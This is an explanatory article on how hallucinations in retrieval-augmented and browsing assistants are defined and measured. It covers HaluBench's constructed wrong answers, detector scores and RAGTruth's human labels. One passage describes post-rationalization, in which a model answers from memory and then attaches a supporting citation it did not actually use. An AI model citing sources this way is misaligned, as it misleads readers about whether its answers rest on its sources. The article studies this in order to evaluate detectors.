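# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented and browsing AI assistants: how it is measured and where detectors fail

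## Retrieval, browsing and what counts as a hallucination

Retrieval-augmented and browsing assistants are AI systems that look up text before they answer a question. Both are built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue a text word by word. Without a search step, the model's answers depend on its parameters, the internal numerical settings produced by training. The information in them goes out of date, and readers have no source to check it against. Searching gives the model fresh text to work from and lets the assistant cite the passage or page behind each statement.

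The assistants' answers still contain statements that the sources they were given or retrieved do not support. Such statements are commonly called hallucinations, and the word is used here only in that narrow sense. Researchers use it in several senses, so a published hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which one applies.

### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the basic method its name, usually shortened to RAG. Before taking any questions, they cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each, and a small neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that related texts get similar lists. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector too. The system scores chunks against the question by multiplying the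 two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It keeps the highest-scoring chunks, five or ten during training and a separately tuned number for testing. A language model, the generator, receives the question and the retrieved text and writes the answer.

The original generator read the question with one passage at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities. A simpler method puts all the passages into one prompt. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give their models five numbered passages and tell them to use only those passages, end each sentence with one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages are insufficient. A model's context is all the text available to it as it writes.

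With this design, the model can still draw on its own memory. Lewis and colleagues counted that as a strength because their system could produce correct answers that none of the retrieved passages contained. But it also makes citations harder to check, because a sentence may come from the passage, the model's parameters or both, and it reads equally well in each case.

A browsing agent runs its own searches. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the process to three actions: search, which returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short snippets; fetch, which returns the content of the page at a given address; and stop. After every step, the model reads the history so far and selects the next action, so it can recover from a poor first query. A deep search agent uses this loop to find a particular fact.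 A deep research agent uses it to collect pages, from which it writes a long, structured report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides this second task into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report.

An agent often writes from extracts or summaries of a page rather than the page itself. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025) reads a page segment by segment, can stop partway, and passes on only the evidence it extracts. In *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025), a separate browsing agent extracts the evidence for the main agent. On long tasks, the agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) can also replace its earlier turns with a summary. A sentence in the final report may therefore rest on a summary of an extract, or on a search snippet alone if the agent never opened the page.

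When a browsing agent takes notes, "the context" can mean either the notes or the original page. An agent can follow its notes exactly and still misreport the page if it made an error when taking them. A reader who clicks the link sees only the page. Any test of a browsing agent has to compare the answer with one of these texts, and the choice can change whether a sentence counts as a hallucination.

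### Faithfulness and factuality

An invented example illustrates the distinctions. An assistant has retrieved a single web page about a clinical trial, and the page contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 412 patients, of whom 38 withdrew."

An answer is faithful if the context supports it, whether or not it is true, and factual if it is true of the world. Suppose the only page in an assistant's context says that 38 patients withdrew from a trial, but this is a misprint and the trial's own records show 36. The answer "38 patients withdrew" is faithful to the page but false. If the assistant answered "36 withdrew" from memory, it would be correct but unfaithful, because nothing in its context supports that number.

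In published examples, models give answers that are factually correct but unfaithful to the supplied context. In *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998, the correct year. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a document that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town. The model is asked where the 2024 games took place *according to the document* and answers Paris, the actual host city.

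People want true answers, but faithfulness is easier to judge. It requires comparing the answer with its context, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues point out can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. Users also supply their own documents, which may conflict with outside sources, and *Lynx* (2024) sets factuality aside for that reason. *Lynx* introduced HaluBench, a test that combines examples from existing collections with new ones made by altering correct answers. Under the paper's definition of hallucination, an answer that agrees with the context counts as faithful even if the retrieved page is irrelevant or the answer is wrong, so a useless answer can get a perfect faithfulness score.

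Four answers about the trial show how the judgement works in practice.

If a page reports that 38 of 412 patients withdrew, an assistant that answers "9.2% of patients withdrew" is not hallucinating. The figure 9.2 appears nowhere on the page, but a reader can calculate it from the two numbers given. A checker that only searched the page for "9.2" would wrongly flag the answer. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made the rule explicit in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, where paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

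"48 patients withdrew." This is a contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the context. The error is one digit long.

If an assistant writes "The trial enrolled 412 Spanish patients" from a page that gives no nationality, "Spanish" is an unsupported addition, meaning that the page neither supports nor contradicts it. The addition may well be true, in which case Maynez and colleagues call it a "factual hallucination", and they were willing to accept one in a summary if it made the summary better. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, agree that such background can help but report that most of the literature treats it with caution. Caution seems right when the answer carries a citation, because a reader who follows the link will not find the patients' nationality there.

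The last answer is "38 patients withdrew", with a citation to a page that does not exist. The context supports the statement, so anyone who compares the two will pass the answer. Only the citation is wrong, and a reader has to try to open the page to find that out.

### The trouble with "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, and the two words do not have stable meanings.

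For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document, while an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. For example, if a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source has 2019, the error is intrinsic. The two definitions are similar but can classify the same error differently. One of Maynez and colleagues' intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentions him only as a candidate and does not establish whether he had been mayor. That looks extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition. Later papers that also define intrinsic hallucinations by contradiction include *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman,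 2025) and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026).

*Lynx* draws the line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. It defines a hallucination as intrinsic if it contradicts the context or adds information the context doesn't contain, and as extrinsic if it doesn't match the facts. This is the same as the distinction between faithfulness and factuality.

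Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" in a third sense, to mean inconsistent with the model's *training data*. By that definition, if a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated, because its training data would support that answer. Bang, Ji and their co-author Pascale Fung had all worked on the earlier survey, so the meaning shifted even among the same people. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow the newer usage and classify any response as intrinsic if the supplied context does not support it.

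In the example of the 412 Spanish patients, the addition is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definitions but intrinsic under those of *Lynx* and of Agnimo and colleagues. If the patients were French, it would be both intrinsic and extrinsic under *Lynx*'s definitions. So a claim that a detector is good at "intrinsic hallucinations" may or may not cover invented details, depending on whose definition is used. The terms "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" avoid this problem because they directly describe how the statement relates to the context.

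The meaning of "factuality" varies in older work, so it needs checking. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers judged factuality against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

### Three questions about a citation

People tend to conflate whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the answer came from it. These questions require quite different kinds of evidence.

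Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, since one can try to open the page or look up the paper. A citation to something that never existed is a fabricated citation. However, a dead link may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that its owner has since removed, and telling the two apart takes an archive or some other record of the page.

Judging whether a citation supports a statement requires reading the cited source. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked human judges to put "according to the cited web pages" before the statement and decide whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. For example, "According to the trial page, 38 patients withdrew" passes if the page reports that number. If the citation leads to a real page about a different trial, the sentence fails and the citation is unsupported,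 meaning that the source exists but does not contain what the answer attributes to it.

A model can cite a document that supports its answer without having taken the answer from that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may already have had the answer in its parameters and picked a document that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, so reading it cannot show which happened. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The last condition depends on how the text was produced,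 and some systems always fail it because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards.

Testing for a causal effect requires changing something and observing the result, as Khan and Bhuyan did in one example. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of the model's answer into another passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon unrelated to the film, and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage. The new citation cannot show where the model found the answer, because the model had already given that answer before the four words were added to the passage.

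A post-rationalized citation to the right page does no harm to a reader who only wants the number of withdrawals, because the page exists and supports the figure. It matters to a reader who wants to know whether the assistant is working from its sources, because an assistant that answers from memory and adds links afterwards will look reliable as long as its memory happens to agree with the pages.

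### How the scores work

Liu and colleagues defined two scores for how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that their cited sources fully support. They count every statement about the outside world as needing one, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer that attaches many pages to every statement can therefore have high recall and low precision. If an answer about the trial makes four statements that need citations, and the cited pages fully support three of them, recall is 3/4, or 75%. If the answer has six citations and three of them support their statements, precision is 3/6, or 50%.

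Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only part of a sentence as good if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence lists two benefits of cycling and each of two cited pages confirms one of them, both citations are good.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 60%, slightly below the ordinary average of 62.5%, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower figure.

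The same vocabulary serves for detectors, the programs that take a context and an answer and return a verdict on whether the context supports the answer. Imagine 100 answers that people have already labelled, 20 of them hallucinated and 80 faithful. (The unit matters. Agnimo and colleagues treat a whole response as hallucinated if annotators marked even one stretch of it, so a long answer with one bad phrase counts the same as a short one that is wrong throughout.) A detector goes through the 100 answers with these results:

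| | Hallucinated answers | Faithful answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the answer | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Detector passes the answer | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. F1 is 73%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88%, but this figure is misleading because a detector that passed every answer would score 80%.

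Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated answers a detector catches and the share of faithful answers it passes. A detector that catches 80% of the hallucinated answers and passes 72 of the 80 faithful ones (90%) scores 85%. One that passes every answer scores 50%, however few are hallucinated, and so does one that flags every answer. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on automated fact-checkers, uses this measure.

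Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which class counts as "positive", meaning the one the detector is meant to find. Chen and colleagues treat hallucinations as positive, as do the figures above. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports the share of unsupported claims caught as the "true-negative rate", so its positive class is *supported* claims. Swapping the classes in the table makes precision 72 of 76 and recall 72 of 80, and raises F1 from 73% to 92%, even though the detector's verdicts are the same. Balanced accuracy stays at 85%.

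Balanced accuracy can hide a high proportion of false alarms when hallucinations are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the same detector, at the same rates, catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 faithful ones. Balanced accuracy is still 85%, but precision falls to 14%, so about six of every seven flagged answers are faithful.

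## HaluBench: tests built by altering correct answers

Researchers need labeled answers to score a detector. People can mark the errors in a model's ordinary answers, but the work is slow and most answers contain none. The alternative is to alter a correct answer to make it wrong. This produces a constructed error, a hallucination made on purpose for a test, as opposed to a natural error, which a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

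Patronus AI, a company that sold a platform for evaluating language models, released HaluBench in July 2024 with the paper *Lynx*. The test consists mostly of correct answers and constructed errors. The paper also introduced the company's own detector, Lynx, and ranked it first on the new test.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Each HaluBench example has a question, a context, an answer and a label marking the answer as hallucinated or faithful. The 14,900 examples, which the HaluBench paper rounds to 15,000, come from six existing datasets. The count of hallucinated answers in the HaluEval part comes from a later rerun by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *From Detection to Diagnosis*.

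| Source | Contexts | Examples | Hallucinated | Origin of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Wikipedia passages | 10,000 | 5,010 | ChatGPT, told to write a wrong answer |
| RAGTruth | Web passages | 900 | 160 | Models answering normally, with errors marked by people |
| FinanceBench | Company financial documents | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, altering a correct answer |
| DROP | Paragraphs that call for counting and comparing | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, altering a correct answer |
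| COVID-QA | Scientific articles on COVID-19 | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, altering a correct answer |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o, altering a correct answer |

That makes about 7,170 hallucinated answers, of which only the 160 from RAGTruth are natural errors.

For the last four datasets, the Patronus team left 500 correct answers unchanged and selected another 500 to alter. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the evidence, and asked for a subtle change that would make the answer wrong. The new answer had to look valid but be clearly false to anyone who inspected the evidence. GPT-4o also described what it had changed. In the paper's notation, an example (q, c, x, y) becomes (q, c, x̃, 1 − y). The question q and context c stay the same, x̃ replaces the answer x, and the label y flips.

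One altered answer from DROP concerns a football game between the St. Louis Rams and the Kansas City Chiefs. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". According to the match report, Lawrence Tynes kicked one from 42 yards and the Rams' Jeff Wilkins kicked one from 41, so the correct answer is the Chiefs. To catch the error, a detector has to find both kicks, infer from the surrounding sentence that Tynes played for the Chiefs, which is never stated directly, and compare the distances.

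An example from FinanceBench asks for PepsiCo's 2018 fixed asset turnover ratio to two decimal places, defined as revenue divided by the average value of its property, plant and equipment. The answer under test is "3.7%". PepsiCo's revenue was $64,661 million, so a ratio of 3.7 implies fixed assets of about $17.5 billion, while 3.7% implies about $1.75 trillion. The paper does not print the original answer, but GPT-4o probably added the percent sign. The sign makes the answer wrong by a factor of 100, although an analyst who saw it in a report might take it for a typo.

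### How good the labels are

Expert annotators checked 50 examples from each of the four altered datasets. They agreed with the label on 92% of the DROP examples, 90% of the FinanceBench examples and 96% of the examples in each of the two medical datasets, or 187 of 200 overall (about 94%). The team then labelled every FinanceBench example by hand and used those labels for the test. For the other three datasets, the sample suggests that roughly one label in twenty is wrong or open to dispute. No independent audit of the labels seems to have appeared since.

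At least one of the five answers that the paper prints as examples of hallucinations looks like a mistake, because the answer from COVID-QA is faithful to its context. The context states that the US Centers for Disease Control developed an rRT-PCR test to diagnose COVID-19, the question asks what kind of test can diagnose it, and the answer is "rRT-PCR test". Either the example has the wrong label or it ended up in the wrong table.

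A detector reads the question, context and answer and returns PASS or FAIL. It is told that the answer must not add information beyond the document or contradict it. Detectors are scored on accuracy, and a model that ignores the requested output format gets no credit. This is why Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 3.3% on a test where guessing would score about 50%.

Formally, an answer is a hallucination if the context does not support it "when contextualized by the question". By this definition, an answer that accurately repeats a figure from a page about the wrong clinical trial is not a hallucination, and neither is an incorrect answer that is consistent with the context.

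This last provision fits badly with the way Patronus made the altered answers. Patronus instructed GPT-4o to make each answer *wrong*, then labeled it *unfaithful*. For "Rams", a wrong answer is also unfaithful, because the word makes a claim only when combined with the question. But suppose the question had been how long the longest touchdown pass was (25 yards), and the altered answer had been "Huard threw an 11-yard touchdown pass to Wilson". The match report supports that sentence, so it would be faithful under the written rule, yet HaluBench would label it a hallucination.

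### The two-thirds that come from HaluEval

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also started from correct answers, but asked ChatGPT for a new wrong answer instead of a minimal edit. They took their questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They gave ChatGPT the passage, the question and the right answer, and described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion the passage does not allow. In their demonstration, the right answer "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70".

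Li and colleagues ran this request in two ways, once with all the instructions in a single prompt and once piece by piece in a conversation, which gave them two wrong answers to each question. They then asked ChatGPT to choose the better one and kept its choice, expecting it to be harder to detect.

HaluEval's instructions limited the wrong answer to about five words more than the right one, but ChatGPT often exceeded the limit. Friel and Sanyal (2023) found in *ChainPoll* that HaluEval's wrong answers averaged 66 characters and its right answers 14. They worked for Galileo, which sells a rival detector, but anyone can repeat the count. The HaluEval example printed in *Lynx* has lengths close to these averages. For a question about which city two skyscrapers are in, the right answer is "New York City" (13 characters), and the hallucinated answer is "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are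 located in Albany, New York." (67 characters).

According to Friel and Sanyal, 90% of the faithful answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that passes every answer shorter than 25 characters and flags the rest would therefore correctly classify 90% of the faithful answers and 95% of the hallucinated ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 92.5%, without using the question or the context. The best detector in the Patronus comparison scored 88.4% on this part of HaluBench.

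Wrong answers also tend to be longer in other settings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports this tendency in a Mistral model's ordinary answers, and finds that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in a set of 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions. But the difference in HaluEval is nearly five to one, large enough to reveal the label from length alone. A detector that has never trained on HaluEval is not particularly likely to use this difference, so the 88.4% probably reflects some use of what the answers say. A detector trained on HaluEval could learn to use length, and one that Chen and colleagues trained on it reached an F1 of 0.996 there.

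GPT-4o's edits are better in this respect. Replacing "Chiefs" with "Rams" leaves the length almost unchanged.

### How Patronus trained Lynx

Patronus made Lynx by further training Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to work as a detector. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training set had 2,400 examples, 600 each from RAGTruth, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA. Patronus altered the answers in half the examples from each dataset, using the same method as for the test. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for every label. For the altered answers, Patronus showed it the change but told it not to refer to the change explicitly. Lynx learned to write its reasoning as bullet points and then give a verdict.

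Lynx's training examples came from the training portions of the source datasets, so it had not simply memorised the test. But the examples used the same kinds of documents as the test, and their errors came from the same model, given the same request. The team also used one prompt both to train Lynx and to evaluate every model. They presented this as a fair comparison, but Lynx, unlike its competitors, had been trained on thousands of examples that used that prompt.

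### The 2024 results

The scores below are accuracies in percent, for models that newer ones replaced long ago. RAGAS splits an answer into statements and scores it by the share that the context supports. Patronus counted an answer as hallucinated if that share was less than half.

| Part of HaluBench | Llama 3 70B, before training | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o | RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 87.0 | 88.4 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
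| RAGTruth | 83.8 | 80.2 | 84.3 | 75.8 |
| FinanceBench | 72.7 | 81.4 | 85.3 | 59.5 |
| DROP | 69.4 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 59.6 |
| COVID-QA | 85.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
| PubMedQA | 82.6 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 67.7 |
| Overall | 80.1 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 66.9 |

Lynx leads GPT-4o by 0.9 points overall, a gap small enough that a different sample of questions might reverse it. Their overall scores are unweighted averages of HaluBench's six parts, so RAGTruth's 900 examples count as much as HaluEval's 10,000.

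*Lynx* states that its 70B model has the highest accuracy on every task, but its own table shows GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scoring higher on RAGTruth and FinanceBench. The Lynx model was trained on examples from four of the six source datasets. On the other two, HaluEval and FinanceBench, GPT-4o averages 86.6% and Lynx 84.9%.

The first two columns show that training added between 7.8 and 17.0 points of accuracy on the four parts that GPT-4o had altered. On HaluEval, where the errors are also constructed but by a different method, it added 1.4 points. On RAGTruth, the only part with natural errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, even though a quarter of the training examples came from that dataset. Lynx gained 8.7 points on FinanceBench without having trained on it, so something it learned carried over to new documents. It may have learned to reason more carefully or to recognize how GPT-4o alters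 answers, but these scores don't show which.

The team acknowledges the drop on RAGTruth in an appendix. They trained another version with 2,000 additional RAGTruth examples, which raised accuracy on RAGTruth to 85.8% but lowered it by 0.2 to 1.6 points on each of the four altered parts.

Two other rows of the table cannot be right. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku have identical scores on DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA (84.3%, 95.0% and 82.9%), although they are 15.6 points apart on HaluEval. The first two of those figures also appear in GPT-4o's row. Sonnet's six scores average 82.6%, but its stated total is 78.8%. Haiku's average 78.1%, but its stated total is 69.0%. If Haiku's total is correct, its scores on those three tests should average about 69%, but the printed ones average 87%. Someone probably copied figures into the wrong cells. The error remains in the paper's second version,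 dated 22 July 2024, so the comparison with Claude is unreliable.

### A detector that always answers "faithful"

In the RAGTruth part, 740 of the 900 answers are faithful, so a detector that labeled every answer faithful would score 82.2%, two points more than Lynx 70B. RAGAS, Lynx 8B and both Claude models also score below this baseline. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest in the 2024 comparison, at 85.0%, less than three points above the baseline.

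A detector that falls below the line can still be useful, because accuracy gives no extra weight to the rarer class. Liu, Yang and colleagues also report recall averaged over the two classes (balanced accuracy). Readers can combine this with plain accuracy to work out how many hallucinated answers each detector caught and how many correct answers it wrongly flagged.

| Detector, on the RAGTruth part | Accuracy | Hallucinated answers caught (of 160) | Faithful answers wrongly flagged (of 740) | Balanced accuracy |
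|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "faithful" | 82.2% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Lynx 8B, version 1.1 | 81.1% | 39 | 49 | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 52 | 70 | 61.5% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 123 | 147 | 78.5% |
| HHEM | 85.6% | 83 | 53 | 72.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini catches about three-quarters of the errors, the most of any model in the table, but it also has the lowest accuracy. Lynx 8B misses three-quarters of the errors, though it scored 97.7% on COVID-QA, where the wrong answers were made by altering correct ones.

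HHEM, a small detector from Vectara, was the only one in the rerun to score above the 82.2% line. But it scored 50.6% on FinanceBench and 50.8% on DROP, no better than chance. Someone choosing a detector by its results on those two parts would have rejected the one that was most accurate on natural errors.

One reason is that FinanceBench and DROP require arithmetic. Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-4B with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 83.0% on FinanceBench and from 54.6% to 76.2% on DROP. On RAGTruth, it lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 78.8%, although balanced accuracy rose by 3.5 points. A detector that can't calculate will fail on a calculated figure such as "3.7%", but may still notice an invented detail.

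Scores from different runs are hard to compare. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on FinanceBench in 2024, while GPT-4.1, a later model, scored 63.2% in the rerun, which used a different prompt. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes an even looser comparison, setting its own detector's AUROC on 200 HaluBench examples beside Lynx's accuracy on the full test. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. The paper's comparison table also lists 15,000 training examples for Lynx, which is the size of the benchmark, instead of the correct 2,400.

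Patronus has retired Lynx and the evaluation platform as products, according to the company's documentation page for Lynx. The page describes Patronus as a research lab that develops training data and simulated environments for AI. Researchers were still using Lynx in 2026.

### The case for and against constructed errors

Altering correct answers has strong practical advantages. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces another test of this kind, points out that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label. A researcher who inserts an error knows exactly where it is. New examples are also cheap to generate, so they can replace old ones that models may have seen in training. Researchers can also reuse work that experts have already done. For example, biomedical specialists wrote the questions and answers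 in COVID-QA, so GPT-4o could be used to turn them into a medical test without recruiting specialists again.

Altering an answer can also produce matched pairs, in which the question and context are the same and the answers differ only in the error. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that collections of natural errors lack such pairs. HaluBench makes little use of them because its team sampled the answers to alter separately from the ones they left unchanged.

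A constructed test like HaluBench cannot show how often an assistant hallucinates, because its makers choose the

 proportion of hallucinated answers. Patronus set it at half in most parts of HaluBench. Researchers can discard these answers and have models generate new ones, as Mala, Gezici and Giannotti do with three small models in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but the new answers need new labels.

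The mix of errors is also artificial. GPT-4o had to write answers that the evidence would show to be false, which favours contradictions over unsupported additions, such as "Spanish" in the example of the 412 patients, which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a compromise they call semi-natural. Researchers create conditions in which a model is likely to err, for example by withholding the passage it needs, and let it make its own mistakes. These errors are genuine, but the kind that those conditions provoke will be overrepresented.

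Chen and colleagues add that the labels may be wrong. A model told to hallucinate may fail to do so, and an answer that is supposed to be correct may contain a natural error. Such natural errors should be rarer in HaluBench, where most of the correct answers came from existing answer keys. Chen and colleagues also mapped the answers in several collections by similarity, and found that HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from its right ones, while natural errors were mixed in among the faithful answers. Their trained detector's F1 was below 0.7 on natural errors. Some of the gap between natural errors and HaluEval has other causes. HaluEval's contexts average only 344 characters and half its answers are hallucinated, and both make a high F1 easier to reach.

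Results so far are mixed on whether training detectors on constructed errors helps them find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that one model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. They did almost as well on errors inserted by two other models, so they had not merely learned patterns specific to the first model. One detector was then tested on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 errors. It caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

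*MAM-AI* (2026) reports a similar result for Lynx 70B, tested on 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Lynx caught almost every hallucination, but its precision was between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on the version of the assistant. Many of the false alarms were refusals or incomplete answers, which altering a complete, correct answer would not normally produce. The assistant's developers had GPT-5 reread every answer Lynx flagged and counted only the contradictions and unsupported additions.

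## Human-labelled collections and the error types they distinguish

Annotators who label natural errors can judge the whole answer, judge each sentence, or mark spans of words of any length.

Labelling a whole answer is quick, but the label doesn't show where the error is or how much of the answer is wrong. Sentence labels are more specific, but many sentences can't be judged alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) drew examples from 14 fact-checking collections and discarded about 42% of them at the start because a language model, shown only the statement, judged it ambiguous or unverifiable. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation."

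Spans are the most precise unit, but people place them differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* that, for the same mistake, one annotator marks a noun, another the full phrase and a third the entire sentence. Annotators also overlook small mistakes as their attention fades. The team instead asked 40 people to rewrite 150 Chinese answers until they were factually correct, and counted every deleted word as an error. On average, 75.6% of annotator pairs treated a word alike, compared with 46.2% for the existing span labels on the same answers.

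That experiment concerned factuality, and rewriting can overcount errors. In one example, an answer named the wrong film as a director's debut, then said in a second sentence that this film won the Palme d'Or. The rewriter corrected the title and deleted the second sentence, although the film the answer named did win.

### One bad sentence

Researchers who need a single label per answer usually count an answer as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span, as *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does.

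Labelling a whole answer as hallucinated because of one hallucinated sentence can make a fairly low error rate look high. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were hallucinated. The summaries in its collection average five sentences. If errors were independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.94⁵) would contain at least one, as would about 71% of 20-sentence reports. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but a long answer will still tend to look worse than a short one with the same error rate per sentence.

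### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), built from 17,790 answers, is the most widely used collection of natural errors. *CORTEX* (June 2026) still described it as the only public retrieval collection known to its authors with human labels fine enough to test a detector word by word.

The answers come from three tasks. For question answering, models received an everyday question and three retrieved passages, and were instructed to say they could not answer if the passages were insufficient. For the data-to-text task, they wrote an overview of a restaurant or bar from a structured Yelp record and up to three customer reviews. The third task was to summarize a news article. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) each answered all 2,965 prompts once.

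Annotators marked the hallucinated spans and assigned each span to one of four types. A span is either a "conflict" (a contradiction) or "baseless information" (an unsupported addition), and either kind can be evident or subtle.

| Type | Source | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record lists reservations as "false" | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer complains that the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
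| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout as "true" | Customers can get takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the "amazing happy hour" | Happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

The line between evident and subtle is not very clear even in the paper's own examples. Niu and colleagues reserve the subtle form of baseless information for inferred details, insights and sentiments, but nobody could infer the hours of a happy hour from a compliment. The hours look at least as invented as the delivery service.

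Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. If both had flagged answers at random at the collection's overall rate of 43%, they would have agreed on 51% of answers by chance. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, 91.8% is about 0.83, which is still high.

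Hallucination rates differ greatly by task. In the last column, "true" means that annotators thought the statement might well be true even though the source did not mention it.

| Task | Answers | Answers with an error | Marked spans | Spans labelled unsupported but possibly true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 | 28.9% |
| Business overviews | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 | 9.8% |
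| News summaries | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 | 8.4% |
| All | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 | 13.5% |

Unsupported additions outnumbered contradictions, especially in question answering, and a large share of both were evident errors. Errors tended to come near the end of answers and news summaries. Business overviews had relatively more errors in the first half, often where the model described attributes such as parking or music.

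Because the tasks differ so much, a detector can score well by recognizing the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) raises this concern. Based on the counts above, a program that flagged every business overview and passed everything else would reach a balanced accuracy of 68% without comparing any answer with its source.

Niu and colleagues added two extra labels so that other researchers could apply different rules. The first, *implicit_true*, marks statements that the source doesn't mention but that may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. These count as hallucinations by default. The second, *due_to_null*, covers blank fields in the Yelp records. If the field for outdoor seating is empty and the model writes that there is none, it has treated "unknown" as "no". The annotators marked this error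 as an evident unsupported addition.

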